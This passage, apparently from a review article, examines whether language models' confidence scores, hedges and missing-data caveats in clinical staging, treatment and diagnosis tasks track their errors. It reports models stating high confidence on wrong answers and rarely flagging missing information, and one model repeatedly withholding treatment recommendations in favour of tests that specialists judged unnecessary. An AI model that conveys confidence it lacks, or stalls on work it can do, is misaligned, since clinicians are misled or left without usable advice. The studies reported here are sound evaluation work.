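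Testoni and Calixto computed this entropy for ten openly downloadable models, using ten answers to each of 1,810 clinical exam questions and shuffling the options every time. Entropy gave the best overall combination of AUROC and calibration, ahead of both measures based on token probability, and it worked well even for a small model. They also summarise an earlier comparison on diagnosis and treatment questions, where agreement across repeated answers outperformed other signals but was still imperfectly calibrated.

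The method takes ten times as much computation, so Testoni and Calixto looked for a substitute that takes less. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the length of that reasoning and how often the model questioned or rechecked itself predicted errors nearly as well as entropy did, and required only one answer. Of the alternatives to a confidence score, this is the closest to a written caveat, because the signal is in the model's own words. But clinicians usually see only the final answer, so they may never read those words.

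Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions on which models tended to reason rigidly. Judged by how consistently they repeated their answers, even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy.

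### Models of late 2026

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested GPT-6 Sol and reached very different results with the same confidence cut-off. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the model answered three sets of medical questions and stated a probability for each answer. It was wrong 237 times, and 180 of those errors (76%) had a stated probability of at least 0.9, so flagging every answer below 0.9 would have caught only about a quarter of the errors.

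Such a flag would still have been informative when it appeared, because answers with a stated probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 41% of the time. The ranking was also informative at the top, where the most confident half of the answers was about 94% correct.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 52 diagnostic cases, and it got 40 right. All 23 answers with a probability of 0.9 or more were correct, so flagging the other 29 would have caught all 12 errors, with a precision of 41%. The AUROC was 0.87, well above most earlier results for stated confidence. The sample is small, but the contrast between the two studies suggests that a hospital can't expect a cut-off from one set of questions to work on another.

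*Jev in Medicine* also shows that better calibration does not always make errors easier to isolate. The Jev model outputs probabilities directly instead of writing them as text, and only 14% of its wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. Yet when the researchers kept only each model's most confident answers, GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate as Jev.

Newer models are not always better calibrated. On the non-medical questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.141 for Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for Opus 4.6. It was 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.344 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the lowest error.

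### Hedges written without prompting

The studies discussed so far asked models for a confidence score or computed one. Sadi and colleagues examined the hedges that models wrote unprompted, and registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. Their experiment, described earlier, used complete and incomplete versions of 142 questions, only 28 of which tested clinical knowledge. The rest came mainly from trivia, school geography and a collection of common misconceptions.

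Two raters divided the answers between them and sorted each one into one of three levels by its wording. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedged, and words such as "definitely" as assertive. They put everything else in the middle level, including plain statements and weaker qualifiers such as "likely".

The five openly downloadable models gave 1,169 answers, not counting refusals and requests for clarification. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. As a predictor of wrong answers, hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

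The next table separates the complete questions from the incomplete ones. The last two rows follow from the published rates.

| | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64% | 64% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 35% | 49% |

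Removing essential information made the models hedge more, but mostly on answers that turned out to be right. The increase on wrong answers was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Hedges were therefore worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones when the question was incomplete, which is when a reader would need them most. Unhedged answers to incomplete questions were wrong almost half the time.

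Sadi and colleagues also searched for something close to a missing-data flag. Of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, only 27 (5.7%) stated which person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that context was missing. The search looked for set phrases, so it may have missed unusual wording. The models often asked for clarification instead of answering, but when they did answer, they rarely mentioned the missing information.

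Several features of the study could have affected these rates. The models were prompted to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats, and three of the five ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even the complete versions could not be answered properly. The coding of hedges was also less reliable than the raters' final perfect agreement suggests, because they agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.50) and then reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

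Two studies closer to medicine found similar results. *MRI-Eval* (2026) examined 5,460 free-text answers from four models to questions about MRI physics and scanner operation. Hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), researchers asked models about drugs that do not exist. Every answer that treated such a drug as real was wrong, yet 66% to 98% of these answers, depending on the model, expressed no uncertainty, so the flag sensitivity of hedging was between 2% and 34%. The measure was generous, since it counted requests for clarification and suggestions that the name might be misspelled as hedging.

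### A correlation of 0.68 with safety

One study seems to contradict these results. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) tested three small or mid-sized open models on 300 questions from worried parents, some real and some written for the test. The number of hedging phrases in an answer correlated with its safety score (r = 0.68), and Zolfaghari describes hedging as a robust safety signal.

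The safety score already includes the hedges, however. An answer could earn up to 15 points:

- 5 for referring the parent to a medical professional;
- 3 for avoiding a definite diagnosis;
- up to 3 for hedging phrases, at one point each;
- 2 for recognising an emergency;
- 2 for giving no drug doses.

Each of the first three hedges therefore raises the score automatically. Examples of hedges include "I am not a doctor" and "should consult", which are closer to generic disclaimers than to doubt about a particular answer. "Consult" also counts as a referral, so "should consult" could earn six points by itself. The prompt also told the models to hedge, to recommend a paediatrician and never to give a definite diagnosis. A model that followed one of these instructions was probably more likely to follow the others.

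Most importantly, nobody checked whether the medical content was correct. An answer could describe the wrong illness, add two disclaimers and receive a high score. Mistral-7B hedged the most of the three models but also gave definite diagnoses most often (13% of answers, compared with 6% and 8% for the others). The correlation shows that several kinds of cautious wording tend to appear together, but not whether any of them indicates an error.

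### From an exam question to a remark in a record

Even a good AUROC on exam questions would be weak evidence that caveats such as "nodal status not documented" are reliable. An exam question usually contains all the information needed and has one right answer among four or five options. A patient's record may lack a decisive fact or support two readings, and a clinician would want a caveat in those cases. A model could assign higher confidence to its correct exam answers because it distinguishes familiar medical facts from unfamiliar ones, yet still fail to detect that a report never mentions the adrenal glands.

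A confidence score applies to the whole answer. If a model gives "T1c N2a M0, stage IIB" a score of 70, the clinician can't tell whether the doubt concerns the tumour, the nodes, distant spread or the staging rules. A caveat about the subcarinal node identifies what to check, but it can contain errors that a score cannot, such as naming the wrong node. A study of scores cannot measure those errors.

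A signal's AUROC also depends on the mix of cases. Exams combine easy and hard questions from many subjects, and a signal can achieve a respectable AUROC by separating the easy questions from the hard ones. The same signal may perform less well in a hospital that uses a model only to stage lung cancer, because the cases vary less. The differences between specialties that Boie and colleagues reported are another reason to test a signal on the task at hand.

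Results on real notes suggest that the gap can be large. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether open models, given hospital notes, recognised when a diagnosis was uncertain. The best model without special training had an accuracy of 0.057. After further training on the task, the models reached 0.59 to 0.66. Exam performance would not have revealed the initial failure or how much of it training could correct.

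## Clinicians' checks of caveats about staging, treatment and diagnosis

A clinician has to judge whether a caveat about a real patient's record is correct, because there is no reference answer to check it against. May and colleagues knew what was missing from their synthetic letters because they had removed it, but a radiologist checking a caveat about an ordinary scan report first has to decide what the report should have contained.

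Two studies from the University of Tokyo come closest to testing such caveats directly. *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment* (Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) used 101 reports on pancreatic cancer, and *Beyond Reporting* (Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) used 38 on cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. Both teams asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, to stage the cancer and list what the report left out. Radiologists then judged the lists. Neither team tested whether the model's stages were wrong more often when it had listed something, and comparable studies of treatment and diagnosis don't answer this question either.

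### How a check is built

A clinician can score whether a caveat is true, whether it is useful, or whether the answer it accompanies is correct. A single "quality" rating would combine these judgments, so a model could score well by writing caveats that are true but not useful.

The result also depends on who judges the caveats and what they see. Fujisawa and colleagues relied on one radiologist with four years of experience, who read only the reports. (They call this an expert consensus in their discussion but describe a single reader in their methods.) A second radiologist might well have found different gaps, since the two physicians in Barlow and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a report was uncertain. Asari and colleagues had two radiologists read the reports and later return to the scans. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician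 notes*, Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with the treatment that patients eventually received. A reviewer who has only the report can confirm that it doesn't mention the skull base, but needs the images to find out whether the tumour had reached it.

Reviewers who see the model's answer first may be biased towards it. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, reviewers therefore labelled the notes of 20 patients before looking at the predictions. The physician in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* rated diagnoses without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To check missing-data flags in a similar way, a clinician would list the gaps in a report before seeing the model's list. This works for the record test, but a radiologist who rechecks a scan because of a flag will know what the flag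 was about.

When reviewers disagree, most teams have them discuss the case or bring in a third reader. Either method produces one label per case but hides how often the experts differed, so agreement before discussion is worth reporting. Tie-breaking rules can also distort a comparison. Xu and colleagues combined the stages from five junior radiologists by majority vote and settled ties with the reference answer, which could only raise the juniors' score.

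Kappa can be low even when two raters usually agree. Hoxha and colleagues asked a medical physicist and a radiation oncologist to rate a model's summaries from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 4.96 and 4.58. The two gave the same rating 73% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.13. When nearly every rating is a 5, two people would often match by chance, and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance.

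### Records and remarks that studies leave out

Many staging studies leave out the records where a caveat would matter most. Xu and colleagues excluded reports with incomplete information or indeterminate staging. *Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models* used fictional cases deliberately written to be complete and unambiguous. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* describes earlier studies of cancer outcome extraction that forced borderline reports into one of two categories or dropped them. Its own system has a third, predefined category for uncertain reports.

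Other studies include the difficult records but leave out the caveats. In *Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging*, Ai, Kwok and colleagues (2026) recorded only each model's final stage, even if the output expressed uncertainty or described alternative scenarios. The researchers already know which stages were wrong, so they would only need to count the caveats in the outputs to test whether caveats track errors.

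A third practice is to score abstention as an error. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, had five models fill in eight registry fields for 5,939 patients. The stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes left a field blank, often explaining that there was insufficient information. The weaker models were more likely to guess. The researchers marked every blank as wrong, so abstention would look like a perfect error flag whatever the record contained.

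The explanations for those blanks may have been correct for the reports the models were given but wrong for the patient's full file. Fuchs and colleagues chose patients who had been diagnosed and first treated within one health system, so the file should have contained every value. But they gave the models only five types of report, from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after it.

### Staging errors when little is missing

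Ai and colleagues recently estimated how often models make staging mistakes when the report contains enough information. They began with 202 MRI reports on mouth cancers and excluded 98, mostly because the report didn't give the tumour's depth of invasion, which the staging rules require. Two head and neck radiologists agreed on the correct stage for each of the remaining 104. An oral surgeon and an oncologist, from the kind of team that would use these reports, staged the same cases. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the five models and the two clinicians.

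| | T category | N category | Overall stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.3% | 88.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.8% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Oral surgeon | 76.9% | 76.9% | 68.3% |
| Oncologist | 74.0% | 77.9% | 71.2% |

Even the best model gave the wrong overall stage for about one patient in five. The overall stage can be right when the T category is wrong, because several combinations of categories lead to the same stage. The differences between ChatGPT 5.4 and the clinicians were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

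Some errors could have changed treatment. Surgeons can usually remove tumours up to category T4a, but many T4b tumours are too extensive for surgery. ChatGPT 5.4 put 7 of the 18 T4b tumours in a lower category. Ai and colleagues found that the models applied a 2020 revision of the staging rules inconsistently, which may explain some of the T errors. Because the researchers had removed most reports with gaps, accurate flags for missing data could have caught few of the remaining errors.

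### Gaps in pancreatic cancer reports

Fujisawa and colleagues gave Claude the Japanese staging rules and asked for the T, N and M categories and the tumour's resectability (whether a surgeon could remove it). Resectability depends largely on how far the tumour touches or surrounds major blood vessels. The researchers also asked Claude to list any missing information for each item and provided a field for notes about uncertainty. The table compares Claude's list with the gaps the radiologist found.

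| Item | Reports with a gap, according to the radiologist | Gaps that Claude also found |
|---|---|---|
| T category | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| N category | 35 | 30 (86%) |
| M category | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Resectability | 6 | 3 (50%) |

Claude therefore found 40 of the 48 gaps. This is a good result for the record test, though the prompt asked directly for missing items, as in May and colleagues' study. Fujisawa and colleagues did not report how many items Claude called missing but the radiologist considered present, so the rate of false flags is unknown.

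Many of the gaps could not have changed the category that Claude had to give. The prompt asked only whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes (N1) or not (N0), but the radiologist also counted a gap when a report omitted the number of affected nodes, which the Japanese rules use to divide N1 into N1a and N1b. The radiologist judged the N category impossible to assign in 16 reports, so the category was clear in at least 19 of the 35 reports with an N gap. In many of these, a flag such as "number of nodes not stated" would have been true without casting doubt on the answer.

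In the published comparison of categories, Claude gave a definite T category for 95 reports and was wrong on 13. The radiologist had found enough information to assign a category in 12 of those 13, and the errors came mainly from misreading that information. For example, Claude did not always recognise that "contact" with a blood vessel is a sign of invasion. Truthful missing-data flags would have marked very few of these errors, although an ambiguity flag about the vessel might have helped.

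Claude was weakest at judging resectability. The radiologist considered three reports impossible to classify, and Claude called all three tumours locally advanced and unresectable. Claude could point out that a report needed to clarify whether the tumour touched a vessel, but it failed to notice when the report omitted how much of the vessel's circumference was involved. This shows that good performance on one kind of gap doesn't carry over to another, even within the same report. Surgery offers the only realistic chance of a cure for pancreatic cancer, so a confident "unresectable" instead of "cannot be determined" could do serious harm.

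### Structures missing from nasopharyngeal reports

Asari and colleagues asked a narrower question, about the T category of nasopharyngeal tumours, which depends on which nearby structures the tumour has invaded. They prompted Claude to assign a T category on the assumption that the tumour had not invaded any structure the report didn't mention. Claude then had to list the unmentioned structures that would raise the category if invaded, and give the new category for each.

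Two radiologists, one with 12 years of head and neck experience and one with four, independently assigned each case a T category and listed the missing structures, then settled their differences by discussion. Claude's T category matched theirs in 35 of 38 cases. The radiologists identified 208 relevant missing structures, and Claude named 81 of them (38.9%). Claude also happened to produce 208 flags, so the share of its flags that correctly named a relevant missing structure was also 38.9%. This share is different from flag precision as defined earlier.

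| Reviewers' verdict on the flag | Flags |
|---|---|
| Correct: unmentioned, and would raise the T category | 81 |
| Invasion would not raise the T category | 57 |
| Structure is not part of the staging rules | 55 |
| Right structure, wrong new category | 9 |
| Report already mentioned the structure | 6 |

Only six flags were rejected because the report had already mentioned the structure. Most of the other incorrect flags concerned structures that could not have affected the stage, such as the skin or the paranasal sinuses in a patient whose tumour was already T4. Watanabe and colleagues found the same problem with clinical scores, where a model may detect that an item is missing without determining whether it matters.

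Discarding all flags for patients with T4 tumours would have removed many of these flags. T4 is the highest category, so no missing structure could have raised it. The published averages imply that Claude produced 55 flags for the 13 patients with T4 tumours, all incorrect by definition. Without those patients, 81 of 153 flags (53%) would have been correct. Software could apply this rule automatically, but it would not help Claude find the 127 relevant structures that it missed.

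The radiologists then checked the MRI scans for tumour invasion of the flagged structures and changed the stage of two patients from T3 to T4. In one, the tumour had extended into the skull, and in the other it had involved a cranial nerve. Both tumours were also T4 under the staging rules in force when the original reports were written, so the original radiologists had understaged these patients.

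These two cases are the most direct evidence that a model-written missing-data flag can help a clinician find a real staging error. The errors were in the reports, and Claude could not have corrected them from the text. The flags helped because a person went back to the images. Using the flags took some effort, since there was about one change of stage for every hundred flags.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the flags. Two radiologists with head and neck experience re-examined scans that colleagues with varying expertise had reported, some of them decades earlier, and this second look might have revealed the same problems without Claude's help. The study had no control group to test this. Researchers could add one by having the radiologists check an equal number of unflagged structures or reread the scans without seeing the list.

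### A separate label for uncertainty

Barlow and colleagues' classifier addresses a different kind of doubt and does not write caveats. It reads a lung-cancer PET-CT report and assigns four yes-or-no labels. Three are for signs of a tumour, affected lymph nodes and metastases, and the fourth is for whether any of those findings is uncertain. The uncertainty label covers all four sources of doubt described earlier. Two can occur together, as when a report describes lung nodules as too small for the scanner to assess but still suspicious.

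The researchers trained the system on reports that one physician had labelled, then tested it on 461 reports from another hospital. They scored each label with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of positive labels that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of true positives that the system finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The uncertainty label's F1, averaged across the "uncertain" and "not uncertain" classes, was 0.87 on reports from the original hospital and 0.77 on those from the other hospital. At the other hospital, the system missed uncertain reports more often than it wrongly labelled reports as uncertain.

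The classifier's score of 0.77 was much closer to the two physicians' scores than to that of a system that never detects uncertainty. The physicians' initial labels scored 0.84 and 0.83 against the consensus they later reached. Only 68 of the 461 reports were uncertain, and a system that called every report certain would have scored 0.46. The classifier's kappa was 0.56 with one physician's initial labels and 0.46 with the other's, both higher than the physicians' kappa with each other (0.38). The 0.56 was with the physician who had labelled the training reports, so the classifier had probably learned some of that person's habits.

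The labelling rule could mislead anyone who uses such data in an error test. The physicians marked uncertain findings as present and also marked the report as uncertain, whereas the UICC advises choosing the less advanced category when in doubt. Suppose a language model follows the UICC and records an indeterminate node as N0, with an ambiguity flag. The N0 would count as an error under Barlow and colleagues' labels. The model's ambiguity flags would then seem to mark errors very well, but only because the model and the physicians followed different conventions for uncertain findings.

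### Notes that mislead both model and clinician

Hoxha and colleagues suggest using a model's mistakes as a sign that a note is unclear. Before radiotherapy, a therapist takes a CT scan to plan the treatment. The order for the scan may name only a broad region, such as "lung", and the precise site is often hard to find in the physician's consultation note. The researchers had Llama 3.3, an open model, name the treatment site from these notes, then compared its answers with the treatment plans later delivered.

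In a test on 52 patients, the model was fully right for 44 and partly right for eight. Partly right answers earned half a point, giving a reported weighted accuracy of 92.3%. But in four of those eight answers, the model added an untreated site mentioned in the note, and both human reviewers gave these errors the highest severity rating.

The physicist and the radiation oncologist also named the site from each note. Their mistakes can be sorted by whether the model also made a mistake on the same note.

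| | Notes the model got right (44) | Notes the model got partly wrong (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist partly wrong | 5 | 4 |
| Radiation oncologist partly wrong | 0 | 3 |

All three of the oncologist's mistakes were on notes that the model also got wrong. This is unlikely to be chance, and it supports the idea that some notes are hard for any reader. But in one of the three cases, the treatment plan had changed after the consultation because a biopsy was negative. The note might have been clear when the physician wrote it, and no caveat based on the text could have predicted the result.

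Using the idea in practice is harder, because a hospital doesn't know which answers are wrong until later. Hoxha and colleagues propose comparing the model's answer with the CT order and looking more closely when they differ. But if the order is for "lung" and the model names the left lower lobe, the two may differ only in level of detail. The researchers acknowledge that the idea needs testing with more patients and with prompts that explicitly ask about ambiguity.

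The researchers' prompt gave the model no way to express doubt. For prostate cancer, it told the model to report the pelvic lymph nodes only if they were going to be treated, so the model had to either include or omit them. It wrongly included them for two patients whose notes both reviewers read correctly. An option such as "nodal treatment unclear" might have replaced these errors with useful warnings, or it might have led the model to add the same warning to many clear notes.

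### Missing information at a tumour board

Treatment decisions are harder to score than stages because more than one plan may be reasonable. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, during the regular meetings of a German tumour board. They ran the models on an ordinary laptop so that patient data stayed inside the hospital. Each model recommended a treatment based on the information that doctors had submitted for the meeting.

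For each of 17 patients, the board reached its own decision before seeing the two recommendations. The ethics committee required this order so that the models would not influence the decision. The board could change its plan only if a recommendation included something the members had overlooked or misjudged. Members could also fill in an anonymous questionnaire on whether each recommendation was medically adequate, could improve the decision or could endanger the patient.

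The board changed its plan once, adding an examination after Gemma's output included a remark about an incidental finding on a staging scan that nobody had followed up. Buhr and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly useful for identifying missing information. They base this on that case, the members' comments and their own observations, and did not score individual remarks about missing information. As in the nasopharyngeal study, the remark exposed a gap in the clinicians' work rather than warning of an error in the model's own recommendation.

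The questionnaires were less encouraging.

| | Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Median adequacy, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Could improve the board's decision | 30% (28 of 93) | 23% (19 of 83) |
| Potentially hazardous | 27% (25 of 93) | 17% (14 of 83) |

These percentages are shares of ratings, not patients, so one dangerous recommendation could count six times if six members rated it. Because the questionnaires were anonymous and optional, the researchers could not tell which ratings came from the same person or calculate standard measures of agreement. Members also knew they were rating a model. The broad definition of a hazard covered advice that contradicted guidelines and anything that might delay diagnosis or lead to the wrong treatment.

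According to the written comments, both models made factual errors, often about whether a patient needed further treatment after surgery. They sometimes ignored clearly documented earlier radiotherapy and mistook a biopsy for an operation to remove the tumour. A clinician who trusted a model because it had correctly flagged a missing examination could still have been misled by the rest of its answer.

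The two models handled missing information very differently. For seven patients, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations. It brought up PET-CT scans especially often, mentioning them for eight patients and requiring them for another five before going further. The board recommended a PET-CT for only one patient. The caveat "No PET-CT available" may have been true in nearly all these cases, but the specialists evidently thought they could decide without one. Some board members complained that the model should have set out a treatment plan for each possible result, much like the conditional answers in Seth and colleagues' study.

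The scoring again counted abstention as disagreement. In the published results, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 59% of cases, compared with 94% for Gemma. But all ten of its definite recommendations matched the board's aim, and the seven mismatches were cases where it had asked for more tests. The board aimed for a cure in 15 of the 17 cases, so a model could match it often without much skill, and the results don't show that gpt-oss-20b abstained on the right patients. Its lower hazard rate may also be partly due to recommending less.

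### Whether clinicians and models agree that a diagnosis is uncertain

For diagnosis, clinicians can first check whether a model recognises uncertainty in another doctor's notes. Hospital researchers tested this with two early ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 174 admission notes. Two clinicians rated the diagnostic uncertainty in each note on a six-point scale and resolved their differences by consensus, and an expert panel confirmed the results. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "certain" or "uncertain", GPT-3.5 agreed with the clinicians on 74% of notes (a kappa of 0.48) and GPT-4 on 71% (0.44).

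This moderate agreement has several possible causes. The models saw only selected parts of each note and may have interpreted the definition of uncertainty differently. The newer version also gave higher uncertainty ratings on average than the clinicians. The study compared opinions about the notes and did not test whether the uncertain diagnoses later proved wrong.

### Training a model to recognise insufficient evidence

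ConfiDx, the system described in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, uses a stricter definition, under which a diagnosis is uncertain if the note lacks evidence for one or more of the official diagnostic criteria. The researchers took the criteria from professional guidelines for diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. A group of cooperating language models then marked the supporting evidence in hospital notes, and medical experts checked the results.

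To create uncertain cases, the researchers masked part of the evidence. In one example, the diagnosis is acute liver failure, which requires that the patient have no history of cirrhosis (long-term scarring of the liver). If the note doesn't establish this, the correct output is still "acute liver failure", but with a caveat that evidence about earlier cirrhosis is missing. The main dataset had 24,367 notes covering 12 diseases, half with complete evidence and half without.

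The team trained four open models on about 17,000 of these notes. Each model learned four tasks together: name the disease, list the evidence for it, decide whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, name what is missing. Training on all four tasks was meant to connect the caveat to the diagnosis, because the disease determines which criteria must be met.

The accuracy figures given earlier for recognising uncertainty (at most 0.057 without training and 0.66 with it) are the proportion of incomplete notes that the models flagged. They don't count false alarms, but these can be estimated from the published F1 scores. Roughly half of the notes flagged by the best untrained model were incomplete, which is what random flagging would achieve when half of all notes are incomplete. After training, about 70% to 77% of flagged notes were incomplete.

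In ordinary practice, fewer notes would be incomplete. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey in which 13.6% of primary-care consultations had missing clinical information. If the best trained model had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in such a clinic, only about a third of the notes it flagged would actually be incomplete. The models also did worse on notes from another hospital, where they recognised an average of 50% of incomplete notes, and on six diseases not in the training data, where they recognised 47%.

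#### Scoring the explanations

The models were much better at recognising that evidence was missing than at naming it. The best model recognised about two-thirds of the incomplete notes, but on an automatic measure the trained models correctly named 21% to 25% of the missing items, up from about 2% before training. A clinician who followed the best model's caveats would therefore often look for the wrong thing.

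Physicians also graded the explanations for 100 incomplete notes. Two physicians worked independently, and a third settled any differences. They gave a score of 1 if fewer than 20% of the expected explanations were correct and 5 if more than 80% were. Before training, the two models they assessed scored 1 on 69 and 75 of the notes. After training, the models scored above 2 on 50 and 53 notes, so the explanations for about half of the notes were still poor.

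These grades measure how well a caveat matched the evidence that the researchers had masked, not whether the diagnosis was wrong. Experts had checked that the masking didn't change the correct diagnosis, so a model could be right about the disease and also right that the evidence was incomplete. Each of the 4,874 notes in the test set has a predicted diagnosis and a predicted uncertainty label. The researchers could compare how often the diagnosis was wrong in notes the model flagged as uncertain and in notes it didn't, but the published results score the two tasks separately.

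#### Comparison with larger models

Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending hospital notes to commercial models, so they used 20 published case reports. They gave every model the correct diagnosis and its criteria and asked whether the report contained enough evidence for that diagnosis. A clinician reviewed all the answers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and the large open model DeepSeek-R1 were right on 45% to 65% of the reports. The trained ConfiDx models were right on 80% to 90%, while the same models averaged 40% without training.

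The gap is smaller than it looks, because each report counts for five percentage points. The best large model was right on 13 reports and the weakest ConfiDx model on 16. All of the large models are now out of date. Supplying the correct diagnosis also made the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where a model with the wrong diagnosis would check the wrong criteria and could report that the evidence for that diagnosis was complete.

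## Audits of error rates in flagged and unflagged records

To find out whether caveats track errors, reviewers have to check both the outputs with a caveat and a random sample of those without one. The flagged outputs show the flag's precision, which is the share of them that contain errors. Adding the unflagged sample lets reviewers estimate sensitivity, which is the share of all erroneous outputs that were flagged. Because a sample is enough, a hospital can run this audit on real records without asking clinicians to label every one.

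Many evaluations check only the flagged records. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* describes a system that looks for mistakes in radiology reports. Two physicians checked every alert against the report, and two radiologists then confirmed or overruled their judgments. The study reports the share of alerts that were right and the number of errors found per 1,000 reports, but neither figure shows how many errors the system missed.

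No published audit appears to have checked both flagged and unflagged records for errors where the flags were caveats a clinical model wrote about its own output. The closest audits test computed signals, such as unusual wording or disagreement between two models. In one of them, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the researchers instructed the model not to hedge or add disclaimers because they thought hedged wording could help errors get past their checker.

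Other studies had suitable caveats but didn't compare them with errors. The system in *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer* labelled some cases "Unknown" and named the missing items in parentheses. The researchers merged all these missing-data flags into a single "Unknown" category before scoring, so they didn't test whether the system had named the right items. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), 11 models judged whether 50 hospital discharge summaries contained the expected elements. When a model marked an element as absent, the clinicians' labels agreed only 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. This checks the models' judgments against the record, not against errors in their outputs, and it suggests that many missing-data flags would be false.

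### Stroke records in an emergency department

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) provide the clearest example of the design in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*. They used a small Llama 3 model to extract items such as high blood pressure, earlier strokes and stroke severity from the notes of 1,166 patients at a Korean hospital. Two automatic checks then flagged doubtful records.

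The first check converted each extracted record into a list of numbers representing its content, compared it with 200 older records that people had validated, and flagged it if it looked unlike them. The second, a retrieval fallback, searched the patient's note for passages that supported each extracted value and flagged the record if no passage was similar enough. The second check is closer to a missing-data flag because it detects a lack of support in the text.

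Two clinicians reviewed all the flagged records and a random sample of the rest.

| Group | Records reviewed | Records with an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by text similarity | 93 | 58 | 62.4% |
| Flagged by the retrieval fallback | 14 | 11 | 78.6% |
| Unflagged, sampled at random | 182 | 7 | 3.8% |

Together, the two checks flagged 107 records, of which 69 had an error, so their precision was 64%. The paper doesn't give their sensitivity, but the size of the cohort makes an estimate possible. Subtracting the 107 flagged records from 1,166 leaves 1,059 unflagged ones. If the error rate in the sample holds for all of them, about 41 contain an error. The sensitivity is then

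$$\frac{69}{69 + 1{,}059 \times \frac{7}{182}} \approx \frac{69}{110} \approx 63\%$$

Seven errors in 182 records are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.9% to 7.7%. That range would mean 20 to 82 missed records and a sensitivity between 46% and 78%.

The estimate assumes that the 182 records are a random sample of the 1,059. The methods describe a 10% sample, which would be about 106 records, and the paper does not explain the larger number. If the reviewers added records that looked suspicious, the true number of missed errors is lower than 41.

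The pipeline's accuracy just before the human review was 86.0%, which suggests a lower sensitivity. Whether that accuracy counts whole records or single items, at least 14% of the records (about 163) should have contained an error, and the flags would have caught at most 42% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the sensitivity of 63%, which is best read as a rough figure.

Ambiguous descriptions caused 45% of the errors, complicated references to time caused 28%, and ambiguous abbreviations, such as "CA" for cancer or cardiac arrest, caused 18%. Only 9% were values the model had invented. A written caveat about ambiguity could in principle identify most of these problems, whereas a similarity score only indicates that something in the record may be wrong.

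### Entropy and missed symptoms

Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) obtained a much weaker result in *VERGE*. Their system, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, searched clinical notes for six warning symptoms of colorectal cancer and for a family history of the disease. A clinician had labelled all 4,033 note-finding pairs, so the researchers did not need to sample.

Hooman and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could reveal findings that the system had overlooked. They flagged "no" answers with high entropy, meaning that the model only weakly preferred "no" to "yes". Of the 571 flagged answers, only 53 (9.3%) were real misses. The researchers conclude that high entropy tracks ambiguous documentation more than it tracks errors.

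The published results also allow an estimate of how many errors the flags missed. The notes contained 702 findings, and the system detected 70.2% of them, so it missed about 209. Roughly a quarter of these misses were flagged. The system gave about 3,450 "no" answers, so about 5.4% of the unflagged ones were wrong. A flagged answer was less than twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so entropy tracked errors, but too weakly to be of much use.

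The conclusion about ambiguity is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers read the flagged misses and found that some notes contradicted themselves, for instance by reporting a symptom and later describing it as resolved. They don't report doing the same for the 518 flagged answers that were right. If the notes behind those answers were ambiguous too, written ambiguity flags on them would have passed the record test but done little to identify errors.

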